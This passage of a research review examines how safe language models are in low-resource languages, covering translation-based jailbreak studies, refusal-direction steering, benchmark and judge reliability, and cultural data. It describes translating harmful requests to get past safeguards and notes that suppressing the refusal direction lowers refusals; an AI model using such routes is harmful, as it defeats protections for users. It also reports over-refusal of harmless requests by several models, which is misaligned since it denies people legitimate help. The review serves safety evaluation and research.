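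GPT-4 judged the answers in the other languages. In Scottish Gaelic, it rated the answers to 71% of prompts as harmful before the training and about 10% afterwards. In Zulu, the rate fell from 65% to about 10% or less. GPT-4's judgements matched people's on 93% of answers in the three languages that both judged, but nobody checked its judgements in Zulu or Gaelic.

The safer model lost between 0.2 and 3.2 points on general benchmarks. Üstün and colleagues looked for over-refusal by reading answers to ordinary prompts in English and Turkish, and found only one doubtful case, a refusal to give harmless financial advice.

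This is good evidence that a small share of refusals in the fine-tuning data can make a model much safer in many languages, and it counts against the bottleneck. These large gains came without a change to pretraining, contrary to the assumption behind the second result on the list. Lucas and colleagues could fairly reply that the pretraining of Aya's base model covered 101 languages, including Zulu and Gaelic. Fine-tuning might fail in a language that was missing from pretraining.

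### The test on English dialects

Lucas and colleagues also cite their own test of guard models, in which the strongest model was 15.7 points less accurate on 50 other English dialects than on Standard American English. Dialects share most of their pretraining text with the standard language, so poor translation and unfamiliar scripts can't explain the difference.

Eight worked examples in the prompt shrank the gap to 1.8 points, but only because accuracy on the standard dialect dropped from 82.8% to 67.7%. Fine-tuning on dialect data raised accuracy to 97.4% and shrank the average gap to 0.2 points or less. However, the guard model still missed harmful text about 6 points more often for six dialect communities.

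Fine-tuning removed almost all of a 15.7-point gap, which seems more natural to stress than the 6 points that remained. Lucas and colleagues take those 6 points as proof that later training can't make up for pretraining. They could come from pretraining, but they could also come from too few examples of the six dialects.

### Harm that a model detects but doesn't refuse

A model that answers a harmful request in Khmer may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway. Only the first problem clearly calls for more pretraining. The answers look the same in both cases, so researchers have to examine the model's internals to tell which problem occurred.

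As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Take the average activations for many harmful prompts and the average for many harmless ones, and subtract the second from the first. The result is the harmfulness direction:

$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert} \qquad s(x) = h(x) \cdot v$$

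Each μ is an average, and dividing by the length of the difference gives v a length of 1. For a new prompt x with activations h(x), the score s(x) measures how far the activations lie along v. A high score means the activations resemble those for harmful prompts.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, used this score to separate the two explanations. They started with PolyRefuse, a set of English prompts that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had machine-translated into 13 languages for *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. Aziz and colleagues extended it to 23 languages and tested versions of Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The table shows how often each model refused harmful requests.

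| Languages | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 high-resource | 85.6% | 94.5% | 83.5% | 87.9% |
| 7 medium-resource | – | – | – | 78.9% |
| 6 low-resource | 28.8% | 70.3% | 32.5% | 43.9% |

The low-resource languages were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. The models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in these languages, so they had not simply stopped making sense or begun refusing at random.

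Next, Aziz and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in the others. They measured how well the scores separated harmful from harmless prompts using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Most languages were above 0.85, including several in which the model rarely refused, so the model had information about harmfulness in those languages that it wasn't acting on.

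The scores may also explain why. In low-resource languages, harmful prompts scored higher than harmless ones but lower than harmful prompts in English or French. As a made-up example, suppose a model tends to refuse once the score passes 6. French prompts average 10 if they are harmful and 2 if they are harmless, while the averages in Khmer are 5 and 1. Harmful Khmer prompts are still easy to tell from harmless ones, but most of them score below 6.

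Both teams found that models refuse less when researchers suppress the direction. Strengthening it has the opposite effect. When Aziz and colleagues added some of the direction to Qwen's activations, refusals of harmful requests recovered in many low-resource settings, though low-resource languages needed more of it than high-resource ones.

The harmful and harmless prompts came from different English datasets, which weakens this evidence. The prompts probably differ in subject and wording as well as in harm, so a high AUC may partly reflect the model recognising words for bombs and hacking. Harder cases, such as how to kill a process on a computer, would better test whether it understands what the user wants. The results did hold on other safety tests, at least for Gemma, whose best classifier was 93% accurate on MultiJail and 90% on IndoSafety, a benchmark for Indonesian languages. Llama's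 results were clearly weaker.

### Correcting the threshold with 64 examples

If the scores are merely too low, a developer can adjust for that. Aziz and colleagues built a correction that doesn't change the model's weights. They combined the harmfulness directions of the ten high-resource languages and trained a small classifier on them. They added 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language to its training data, so that it could learn to separate the two in a language such as Khmer. The system classifies each user prompt, then strengthens the harmfulness signal if the prompt looks harmful and weakens it if not.

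The measure of success is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. A perfect model would score 100, and a model that refused everything would score 0. The table shows averages over the six low-resource languages.

| Model | No correction | High-resource data only | With 64 target-language examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
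| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

With the same data, two other methods, CAST and AdaSteer, averaged 33.6 and 6.8. CAST was therefore no better than leaving the models unchanged, and AdaSteer made them much worse, because it led them to refuse more than half of harmless requests. With the new method, the models refused 67.2% of harmful requests and 12.7% of harmless ones.

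Qwen and Gemma needed no examples in the target language for most of their improvement, but Llama got worse without them. A community that can't find out how its model would behave without the 64 examples would be wise to collect them, which is a small job. Examples from one low-resource language also often worked for another, although much less reliably in Llama.

A score of 54.5 is still far from safe. After the correction, Qwen refused only 32% of harmful requests in Amharic and declined almost half of the harmless ones in Yoruba. The remaining failures had different causes in the two models. The classifier had labelled 94% of the harmful requests that Gemma still answered as harmless, and better calibration might fix this. But it had caught 68% of those that Qwen answered. Qwen answered them even after the system strengthened the signal, so adjusting the classifier's threshold would not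 be enough to fix Qwen's failures.

The correction requires access to the model's activations, so a community can't apply it to a closed chatbot. All three models are open, date from 2024, and have 7 to 9 billion parameters. Larger or newer models may work differently, and nobody outside the companies that make closed models can check those models this way.

### The case that the signal is too weak

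Wang and colleagues had given a different explanation a year earlier. They found that harmfulness directions are roughly parallel across languages, which fits the later results. But they also found that harmful and harmless prompts form less distinct groups outside English, and argued that this makes models easier to fool.

They measured the grouping with a silhouette score. For each prompt, let a be its average distance from the other prompts of its own kind and b its average distance from prompts of the other kind. The score is

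$$\text{silhouette} = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

averaged over all prompts. It is close to 1 when the two kinds form tight, distant clusters and close to 0 when they overlap. The table gives this score for three models, followed by the share of harmful requests that each model answered.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 / 1.9% | 0.39 / 9.6% | 0.31 / 0.4% |
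| German | 0.22 / 3.5% | 0.24 / 13.5% | 0.29 / 1.4% |
| Chinese | 0.23 / 11.9% | 0.20 / 14.9% | 0.28 / 3.1% |
| Thai | 0.24 / 10.0% | 0.21 / 21.0% | 0.28 / 4.5% |
| Yoruba | 0.32 / 82.9% | 0.29 / 74.0% | 0.23 / 56.6% |

English has the clearest separation between harmful and harmless prompts in every model, as the theory predicts, but Yoruba doesn't fit the theory. In Llama and Qwen, Yoruba prompts are better separated than German ones, yet Llama answered 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and under 4% in German. Wang and colleagues suggest that harmful Yoruba prompts sit in a tight cluster, which raises the silhouette score even though the cluster isn't far from the harmless one. If so, the score isn't a good guide to which languages are unsafe.

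The two accounts are easier to reconcile than the title of Aziz and colleagues' paper suggests. Clusters can be closer together in Yoruba than in English and still be in the right order, which is all that a high AUC requires. When Wang and colleagues strengthened the English direction in Gemma, the model answered no harmful requests in most languages, and in Yoruba the share it answered fell from 58% to 28%. Strengthening the direction therefore removed about half of the Yoruba failures. Fixing the other half may require better knowledge of Yoruba, and more pretraining could help with that.

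Pretraining matters more for a model's usefulness than for its refusals. To show that their correction did no harm, Aziz and colleagues tested the models on multiple-choice exam questions in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba. Scores hardly changed, but they were between 23% and 35% to begin with, and guessing would get about 25%. A model can apparently detect a Sinhala request for bomb-making instructions while knowing too little of the language to pass a school exam. Adjusting its refusals will not make it a good assistant for Sinhala speakers.

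### Where cultural knowledge drops out

All of this evidence concerns refusal, mostly of requests that nearly everyone would call harmful. It doesn't show whether a model knows what a community considers rude, or how its members would want a family dispute handled. To study that kind of knowledge, Sahu and colleagues used a language model to label 5.6 million examples from ten public training datasets according to whether they contained cultural content, such as festivals, social norms or stereotypes.

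| Stage of training | Dataset | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX | 65.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Dolci Instruct | 12.1% |
| Preference training | UltraFeedback | 17.9% |
| Training to reason | OpenThoughts | 0.8% |

Later training stages contain a smaller share of cultural content, partly because they contain so much mathematics and code. But the share also falls within the humanities and arts, from 88% in pretraining to 49% in fine-tuning and 36% in preference training.

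The real decline is probably smaller than the table shows, because the team labelled whole documents from pretraining but only the users' prompts from later stages, and a long document is more likely to mention a festival. They also took 10,000 documents from each language other than English, so small languages make up a much larger share of the sample than of the full dataset. People agreed poorly with one another about what counts as cultural, and the labelling model agreed with them about as poorly.

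Even so, these results suggest that pretraining is not the main stage where culture goes missing, because cultural content is common in pretraining text and scarce in the data used afterwards. If the later stages are the problem, developers can fix them without pretraining a new model. The Aya dataset, which volunteers wrote for fine-tuning, has cultural content in 68% of its examples, slightly more than the pretraining text.

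Picking out the cultural examples isn't enough, however. Sahu and colleagues fine-tuned a small multilingual model on the 15% of a translated dataset that had cultural labels. Its score on NormAd, a test of social norms in different countries, rose by only 0.2 points. Its scores fell by 0.8 points on knowledge of everyday life in different cultures and by 5 points on mathematics.

Keeping the whole dataset and labelling each example with its country, subject and type of cultural content worked better. Leaving out many of the labels at random taught the model to infer them. Compared with training on the same data without labels, the NormAd score rose by 8 points and the score on a test of social bias by 6. The score for everyday cultural knowledge fell by 1 point, which is unsurprising because labels add no new facts about how people live. The model seems to have become better at using what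 it knew.

For small cultures, the problem may still begin in pretraining. Of the 50 places that appear most often in the cultural part of CulturaX, only one is in Africa and only one is in South America. Sahu and colleagues expect knowledge of rarely mentioned places to be doubly hard to learn, because the text about them is often in a rarely used language as well. Prompting can't elicit Puno's customs from a model trained on almost no text about the place, so someone has to supply the facts, though they could do so in fine-tuning data. Sahu and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how much cultural data a model needs, or how much of what it learns in pretraining is erased by later training.

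Few communities could pay for pretraining, even where governments are building their own models. To limit the cost, Lucas and colleagues ask for small, purpose-built safety datasets instead of an equal share of text for every language. They would start with about 20 languages in which people already use language models heavily. Meanwhile, speakers of the several thousand other languages would have to rely on training after pretraining.

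## How much less safe are models outside English?

In 2023 leading chatbots were far less safe in low-resource languages than in English. The strongest proprietary models have since closed most of that gap in the languages that researchers usually test, and a few models are now safer outside English. Small open models are still much more likely to give harmful answers in languages such as Bengali and Swahili than in English. For most of the world's languages nobody has reliable safety figures, and two tests of the same model can give results that differ tenfold.

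### The first measurements

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, tested GPT-4 on 520 harmful requests in English and in translations into twelve other languages. They labelled each answer harmful, a refusal, or unclear, which meant that it was nonsense or neither helped nor refused. The table shows seven of the languages.

| Language | Harmful | Refused | Unclear |
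|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Hindi | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0% |

The best-known number from this paper is 79%. It combines the first four languages in the table and counts a request as a failure if GPT-4 gave a harmful answer in any of them. The average for one of these languages alone was 35%. The combined figure fairly measures what someone determined to misuse GPT-4 might have achieved, but it overstates the risk to a person who speaks only Zulu. Lemofouet and colleagues quote the 79% simply as the success rate for low-resource languages.

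About two thirds of the answers in Hmong and Guarani were unclear, often because GPT-4 named the language or translated the request instead of responding to it. These two languages probably look safer than Zulu only because GPT-4 understood them less well.

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also considers people who write in their own language without trying to get around a model's safeguards. Its MultiJail dataset has 315 prompts in each of ten languages. Prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely as those in high-resource ones to produce harmful content. ChatGPT responded unsafely to fewer than 1% of the prompts in English and to an average of 10.2% in the other languages. Combining languages inflated the figure here too, to 44.8% when a prompt counted as a failure if it produced a harmful answer in any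 language.

*All Languages Matter* introduced XSafety, a larger benchmark with about 28,000 prompts in ten languages. All four models tested were less safe outside English, and they were least safe in Bengali, Hindi and Japanese. Japanese has far more text on the web than Bengali, so even in 2023 the ranking didn't simply follow the usual resource tiers.

### Newer models

Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, repeated the MultiJail test on 13 models, most of them released in 2025 or 2026. The average unsafe-response rate was 24.5% in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones, a difference small enough to be chance. But the average conceals large differences between models:

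- Llama 3.1 8B was 17.4 points less safe in low-resource languages, EXAONE 3.5 was 9.4 points less safe and Mistral Large 3 was 8.8 points less safe.
- Gemini 3 Pro was 2.8 points less safe. Lee and colleagues write that all the frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within 1 point, which doesn't match this figure.
- GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were very slightly safer in low-resource languages.

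Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* and warn that averaging scores across languages can be misleading because it hides differences between them.

*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) found a similar divide between closed and open models. The table shows how often models responded unsafely to 200 plainly worded harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark.

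| Model | English | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0% | 8.0% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0% | 15.5% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5% | 38.0% | 33.0% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 54.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% |

Models tended to respond unsafely more often in languages where their general accuracy was lower (correlation of −0.70). This pattern roughly held for the open models but not for Claude Sonnet 4, for which English was one of the least safe languages.

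In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect safety scores both in English and across the four languages tested. Because both reached the maximum score, a harder test might still reveal a gap between English and the other languages. The other twelve models scored an average of 0.03 lower across the four languages than in English, on a scale from 0 to 1. The four languages include English, so the drop in the other three must be about a third larger. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall, which means it scored about 0.49 outside English.

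Models may also appear safer in another language because the test prompts work less well there. The main test by Lee and colleagues compared English and Korean on 1,235 tasks about weapons, terrorism, crime and leaks of sensitive information. Across 14 models, the harm score was about 10 points lower in Korean on a 100-point scale. Many of these prompts disguised the request. When the team replaced them with short, direct requests, closed models were still slightly safer in Korean than in English, but open models were less safe.

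### Models that are least safe in English

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They tested 16 closed models from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek), most of them at several randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every MultiJail prompt ten times in each of the ten languages, producing 1.9 million responses, which GPT-5.2 graded.

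A raw failure rate doesn't show whether the model, the language or the prompt was at fault. To separate these, Zhang and colleagues borrowed item response theory, which examiners use to distinguish a student's ability from the difficulty of a question. Their formula for the probability that model j responds safely to prompt i in language L is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\Big(\alpha_i \big[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})\big]\Big)$$

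As in the Bradley–Terry model, σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. Here the scores are the language model's ability and the task's difficulty.

- θ_j is the model's general ability to respond safely.
- δ_jL is how much better or worse this model does in language L than in English.
- β_i is how hard the prompt is in English.
- γ_L is the extra difficulty of the language, which is the same for every model and prompt.
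- τ_iL is any further difficulty that this prompt has in this language, for example because of a bad translation.
- α_i is how sharply the prompt distinguishes safer models from less safe ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. In a made-up example, a model has an ability of 2, and a prompt has a difficulty of −1 and an α of 1. The gap is 3, so the model responds safely 95% of the time. If the model loses 0.3 of its ability in Javanese and the language adds 0.5 to the difficulty, the gap falls to 2.2 and the model responds safely 90% of the time. If this particular prompt is harder by another 1.5 in Javanese, the rate falls to 67%.

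The formula could fit the same failures by treating either the language or every prompt in it as hard. To prevent this ambiguity, Zhang and colleagues picked 40 prompts that worked much the same way in every language and kept their τ close to zero. They also used a statistical method that set τ near zero for the other prompts unless there was strong evidence in the data against it.

Of the 61 configurations tested, 22 failed most often in English. Those 22 represent few distinct models, because they are all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two Claude ones, and many are the same model at different settings. DeepSeek failed only about 3% of the time overall, so its differences between languages were small. Grok's were large. It gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

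Misunderstood prompts don't fully explain why Grok seemed safer in Bengali than in English. The researchers had another model look for signs of misunderstanding in Grok's responses, and it found them in just 2.2% of cases. After a correction for these, Grok's failure rate was still 6 to 9 points higher in English than in any low-resource language. They also read 300 pairs of prompts and responses from configurations that did worst in English. The English responses complied in detail, while the ones in low-resource languages were short refusals. Nobody has yet explained the difference, though Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may aim for different balances of helpfulness and safety.

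A repeat of the study with XSafety covered 53 of the configurations, leaving out eight Gemini ones because of technical errors. English was again the least safe language for 22, but these included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones than before. For GPT models, whether English appears more or less safe than other languages can therefore depend on the benchmark.

A model with no overall gap can still have weak points in a particular language. In Javanese, 44% of prompts were harder than the language's general difficulty would predict, compared with 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other languages. Prompts about theft and weapons were especially likely to be harder than predicted. Models also answered less consistently in low-resource languages, sometimes refusing and sometimes complying with the same prompt. A test that collects only one answer per prompt is therefore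 less reliable in these languages, which also have the fewest other tests to check its results against.

MultiJail has faults of its own. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali found problems in 11% of the translations they checked, and in six cases a serious mistranslation had probably made a prompt unusually hard. One changed "hot-wire a car" to "warm a car". A model also rated 45 of the 315 English prompts as harmless or mostly harmless. One of these is a question about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card, and the benchmark counts a refusal to answer it as safe.

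### The 79-language study

*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. It measured how often a model that had answered a prompt safely in English answered the same prompt unsafely in another language. This bypass rate averaged between 21.9% and 44.4%, depending on the model.

Migone is a vice-president of Welo Data (Welo Data, 2026), which sells multilingual training data and so profits if developers think the gap is large. Welo Data (2025) had already announced results for ten models and 79 languages, which suggests that the models date from 2025 or earlier. According to the announcement, low-resource languages *can* make a harmful response four to five times as likely. For hate and discrimination, for example, rates rose from below 10% in English to between 40% and 50% in several languages. The company's sales page,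 *Multilingual AI Infrastructure*, omits the "can" and states that unsafe rates are four to five times higher. Welo Data's commercial interest is a reason to look closely at how the measurements work, though it doesn't make them wrong.

The bypass rate can be high even when a model is equally safe in both languages. Write U_E for the share of prompts that get an unsafe answer in English and U_L for the share in another language. Then

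$$\text{gap} = U_L - U_E \qquad \text{bypass rate} = P(\text{unsafe in } L \mid \text{safe in English})$$

Suppose a model fails on a random 10% of prompts in every language. Out of 100 prompts, the expected results in English and Hausa are:

| | Safe in Hausa | Unsafe in Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe in English** | 81 | 9 |
| **Unsafe in English** | 9 | 1 |

The model gives unsafe answers to 10 of the 100 prompts in each language, so the gap is zero. But of the 90 prompts it answers safely in English, it answers 9 unsafely in Hausa, which is a bypass rate of 10%. The rate is also 10% in the other direction, from Hausa to English. A simple check would be to run the English prompts twice. If 10% of the prompts answered safely the first time get unsafe answers the second time, a 10% bypass rate in Hausa is no evidence of a gap.

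Canadian researchers compared two models in English and Cantonese as part of a test that several governments ran together. They found that cases where only the English answer was acceptable were as common as cases where only the Cantonese answer was. The bypass rate for Cantonese would have been above zero even though neither language was safer.

But random failures can't easily explain rates as high as Migone's. If a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of English prompts, a bypass rate of 21.9% means that at least 19.7% of all the prompts got unsafe answers in the other language, nearly 10 points more than in English. For the gap to be zero, the model would have to fail on at least 18% of prompts in English, or at least 31% if the bypass rate were 44.4%. Some models may be that unsafe in English, but probably not all ten.

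The ranking of the models is much less certain. Migone tried three ways of choosing which prompts to count, and nine of the ten models changed rank though their answers stayed the same. One probable reason is that each model is scored on a different set of prompts. A model that fails on the hardest prompts in English is not scored on them in Hausa, while a safer model that passes them is.

The results by language are also hard to interpret. Unsafe answers were concentrated in certain language families, and Welo Data names Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan as the worst. But Migone acknowledges that machine translation also tended to fail in these families. A garbled prompt may produce a strange answer, which a judge may then label as unsafe. However, the models differed in how they handled each family, and those differences remained after the checks for bad translation.

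Zhang and colleagues and Migone could both be broadly right, because they tested different languages. The low-resource languages in MultiJail are Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which have tens or hundreds of millions of speakers and appear in many safety tests. Developers have had years to fix problems in these languages, but most of Migone's 78 languages have had no such attention. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training is rarely done outside English and, when it is, covers only a handful of high-resource languages. Most safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

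### What government institutes found

Government safety institutes and offices from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and North America worked together on the joint test that included Cantonese, so that people who knew each language could check the results. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe this test of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. They translated over 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages, including French and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. A model judged the answers first, then people did, and the human label was used when the two disagreed.

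On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Results in the other languages were generally slightly worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Mandarin and Japanese trailed English, as Swahili did, so the gap didn't closely follow how well resourced a language is. For Swahili, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of language, and the two models were up to 31 points apart in a single category.

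Both models did worse on privacy in English than in other languages. Compared with the language in which each model did best, the share of acceptable answers in English was about 8 percentage points lower for one model and 14 points lower for the other. In a typical English failure, the model warned that finding someone's address without consent may be illegal, then explained how to find it.

These results come from two models that are now old and, in most languages, from a single run with few annotators. The organisers call the results indicative, and were more interested in whether model judges can be trusted.

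### How reliable model judges are

Paying people to read 1.9 million answers would cost too much, so large safety tests depend on model judges. In the joint test, the judge and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including English and Swahili, they disagreed on no more than 5%. The disagreement in Japanese is larger than the difference in safety between languages that the test was meant to measure.

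The judge's most common error was accepting answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. Such errors make a model look safer than it is. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named person and asked whether they could run a DNA test on it. The model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the human annotator thought it encouraged the user to go ahead.

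A judge that looks for explicit refusals could also miss indirect ones. Vij and colleagues report that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tend to be indirect, since a flat "no" would be rude.

Lee and colleagues measured how well 14 model judges agreed with people, using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When the prompts were translated into Korean, agreement with people was lower than in English for 13 of the 14 judges. Claude Opus 4.5's kappa fell from 0.80 to 0.65. The panel of judges that worked best in English also lost much of its accuracy in Korean, so a developer who chooses a judge by its performance in English may get one that does poorly in Korean.

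Some models refuse to act as judges. *AfriGuard* (2026) found that up to 70% of judgements on unsafe prompts in African languages failed or were blocked, even though the instructions made clear that the model was acting as a judge. If researchers leave out the missing judgements, the remaining sample will contain too few of the most dangerous prompts.

Zhang and colleagues had better results with GPT-5.2, which agreed with human evaluators on at least 93% of a sample of 300 responses. But native speakers checked only the Chinese, Thai and Bengali responses. Evaluators read the responses in other non-English languages through Google Translate. Atil and colleagues had native speakers check their labels in nine languages but found none for Swahili, where some of their models did very badly.

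Several teams have tested Llama 3.1 8B, so comparing their results can show how much their methods matter. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, used the same benchmark as Atil and colleagues, with a small guard model as the judge. Wang and colleagues used other prompts, translated the answers back into English and had a different guard model grade them.

| Test of Llama 3.1 8B | English | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
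|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atil and colleagues | 6.0% | 54.0% | 45.0% | – |
| Gaikwad | 0% | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1.9% | – | – | 82.9% |

Even though Gaikwad used only 50 prompts of this type, the Bengali rate should be below 19%. The most likely explanation is that a judge with a billion parameters misses most harmful answers in Bengali, though differences in translation may also contribute. Gaikwad acknowledges that no Yoruba speaker checked the labels. The model was safest in English in all three tests, but few of their other results match.

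Gaikwad also tested 25 prompts with background text. For these, 24% of responses were unsafe in Yoruba and 0% in English. Across both types of prompt, 9.3% of responses outside English were unsafe, compared with 79% in 2023. Gaikwad suggests that the drop reflects two more years of safety training. But the 79% combined four languages and came from a different company's model, so the comparison can't show progress.

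### Safety that comes from not understanding

In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), researchers gave six models 400 prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and people labelled the answers for comprehension and harm. Most models refused less often and gave more harmful answers in the two Nigerian languages than in English. Where a model understood little, its apparent safety was mostly a failure to engage with the request. This was the main problem in Yoruba. In Pidgin, which is much closer to English, the prompts most likely to get past the safeguards were requests for cultural stereotypes.

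The low rate of incomprehension that Zhang and colleagues found in Grok doesn't contradict this, because Grok is a large commercial model and they didn't test Yoruba. Weaker models often get suspiciously good safety scores in the languages they handle worst. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested open models in dozens of languages and found that Olmo 32B gave harmful answers to 24.4% of requests in Albanian and 17.2% in Arabic but only 2.8% in Amharic, where its safety training is unlikely to have worked best.

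When a model is safe only because its answers are incoherent, that safety disappears as the model improves. Once it learns enough Amharic to answer properly, it can also answer harmful requests, and its unsafe-response rate may rise unless developers have trained it to refuse them. *AfriGuard* therefore scores safety separately from language quality and gives no credit to an answer that is harmless only because it is incoherent.

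### What ordinary users experience

Most people have no harmful intent when they use a chatbot, but a wrong answer can still hurt them. A Hausa speaker might ask whether a skin cream is safe for a baby, or whether it is safe to mix two cleaning products, and the model could misread the question and approve something dangerous. Tests built from malicious requests don't detect such mistakes, so a model that refuses every one of those requests could still make them.

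Models may also handle prejudice less well in other languages than in English. Researchers who collected 800 responses from four chatbots found much weaker protection against antisemitism in Persian, according to Israel National News' *AI chatbots consistently fail to identify, reject antisemitism in Persian* (2026).

Models can also refuse more safe requests outside English. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) compares two small open models in English and 11 other languages on 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts. Llama 3.1 8B became too permissive outside English. It refused 97.5% of the unsafe prompts in English but only 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish. Qwen2.5 7B refused unsafe prompts about as often in every language, so a test with only unsafe prompts would have found no problem. But it refused 6.4% of the safe prompts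 in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages.

A model can look very safe because it refuses too much. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B gave almost no harmful answers but also refused many harmless requests in every language. Among the Korean models Lee and colleagues tested, Solar Open had a low harm score and the highest over-refusal of all, at about 19%. The other three Korean models rarely refused harmless requests but gave more harmful answers than most models.

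People who never use a chatbot can face the same two errors, because platforms use automated systems to decide which posts to remove. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that these systems both silence minority speech and miss real abuse because they classify a message by its words more than by what the writer is doing with them. One study they review found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive when they were in African American English. In another, many prominent drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists, because the software classified affectionate insults as hostile. Such systems can also miss an adult who politely asks a child to keep their chats secret, because the request contains no offensive words.

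Sabadin and colleagues tested five systems, from a simple list of keywords to two recent guard models, on messages in 11 languages. The messages included harmful and harmless ones that used the same words. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling them apart. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but remained close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew. These results support the claim that current systems rely too heavily on wording, but the team has not yet tested whether a system based on behaviour would treat languages more equally. Two of the three authors work at Tuteliq, a Swedish company, but all five systems they tested were open.

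If a platform makes such a system stricter, it will catch more abuse but also remove more ordinary speech. Only a system that understands the language better can reduce both missed abuse and wrongful removals. A platform that publishes only one of these error rates can therefore give a false impression of how it treats a language. For instance, a filter that never flags anything in Tigrinya would never wrongly remove a Tigrinya post, but it would let every threat through.

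## Can translated, synthetic or simulated judgements stand in for people?

Most safety figures for low-resource languages come from translating English prompts and having a model grade the answers. Developers make training data in much the same way. Researchers who want to stretch a small sample think these substitutes for human judgement are good enough for most purposes. Those who want communities to write the norms think the substitutes leave out whatever is particular to the community, which was the reason for asking its members.

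A record of a human judgement has a question, one or more answers and a verdict on them. A model can supply any of these parts, and datasets that researchers describe as culturally grounded differ greatly in which parts came from people.

### Questions from experts, conversations from models

Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, started from questions that people had written. For a Google-led project called the Amplify Initiative, 155 experts in six African countries, including doctors, lawyers, bankers and religious leaders, wrote questions that might draw a bad answer from a chatbot. One described a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from the health risks. The team used some of the English questions to build a test for guard models:

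1. GPT-5 read each question, along with its country and subject, and wrote five to eight rules for how a chatbot should behave in such a case.
2. Two other models wrote conversations of three to five turns. In one version the chatbot kept to the rules, and in the other it broke at least one.
3. Google Translate turned the rules and conversations into African languages.
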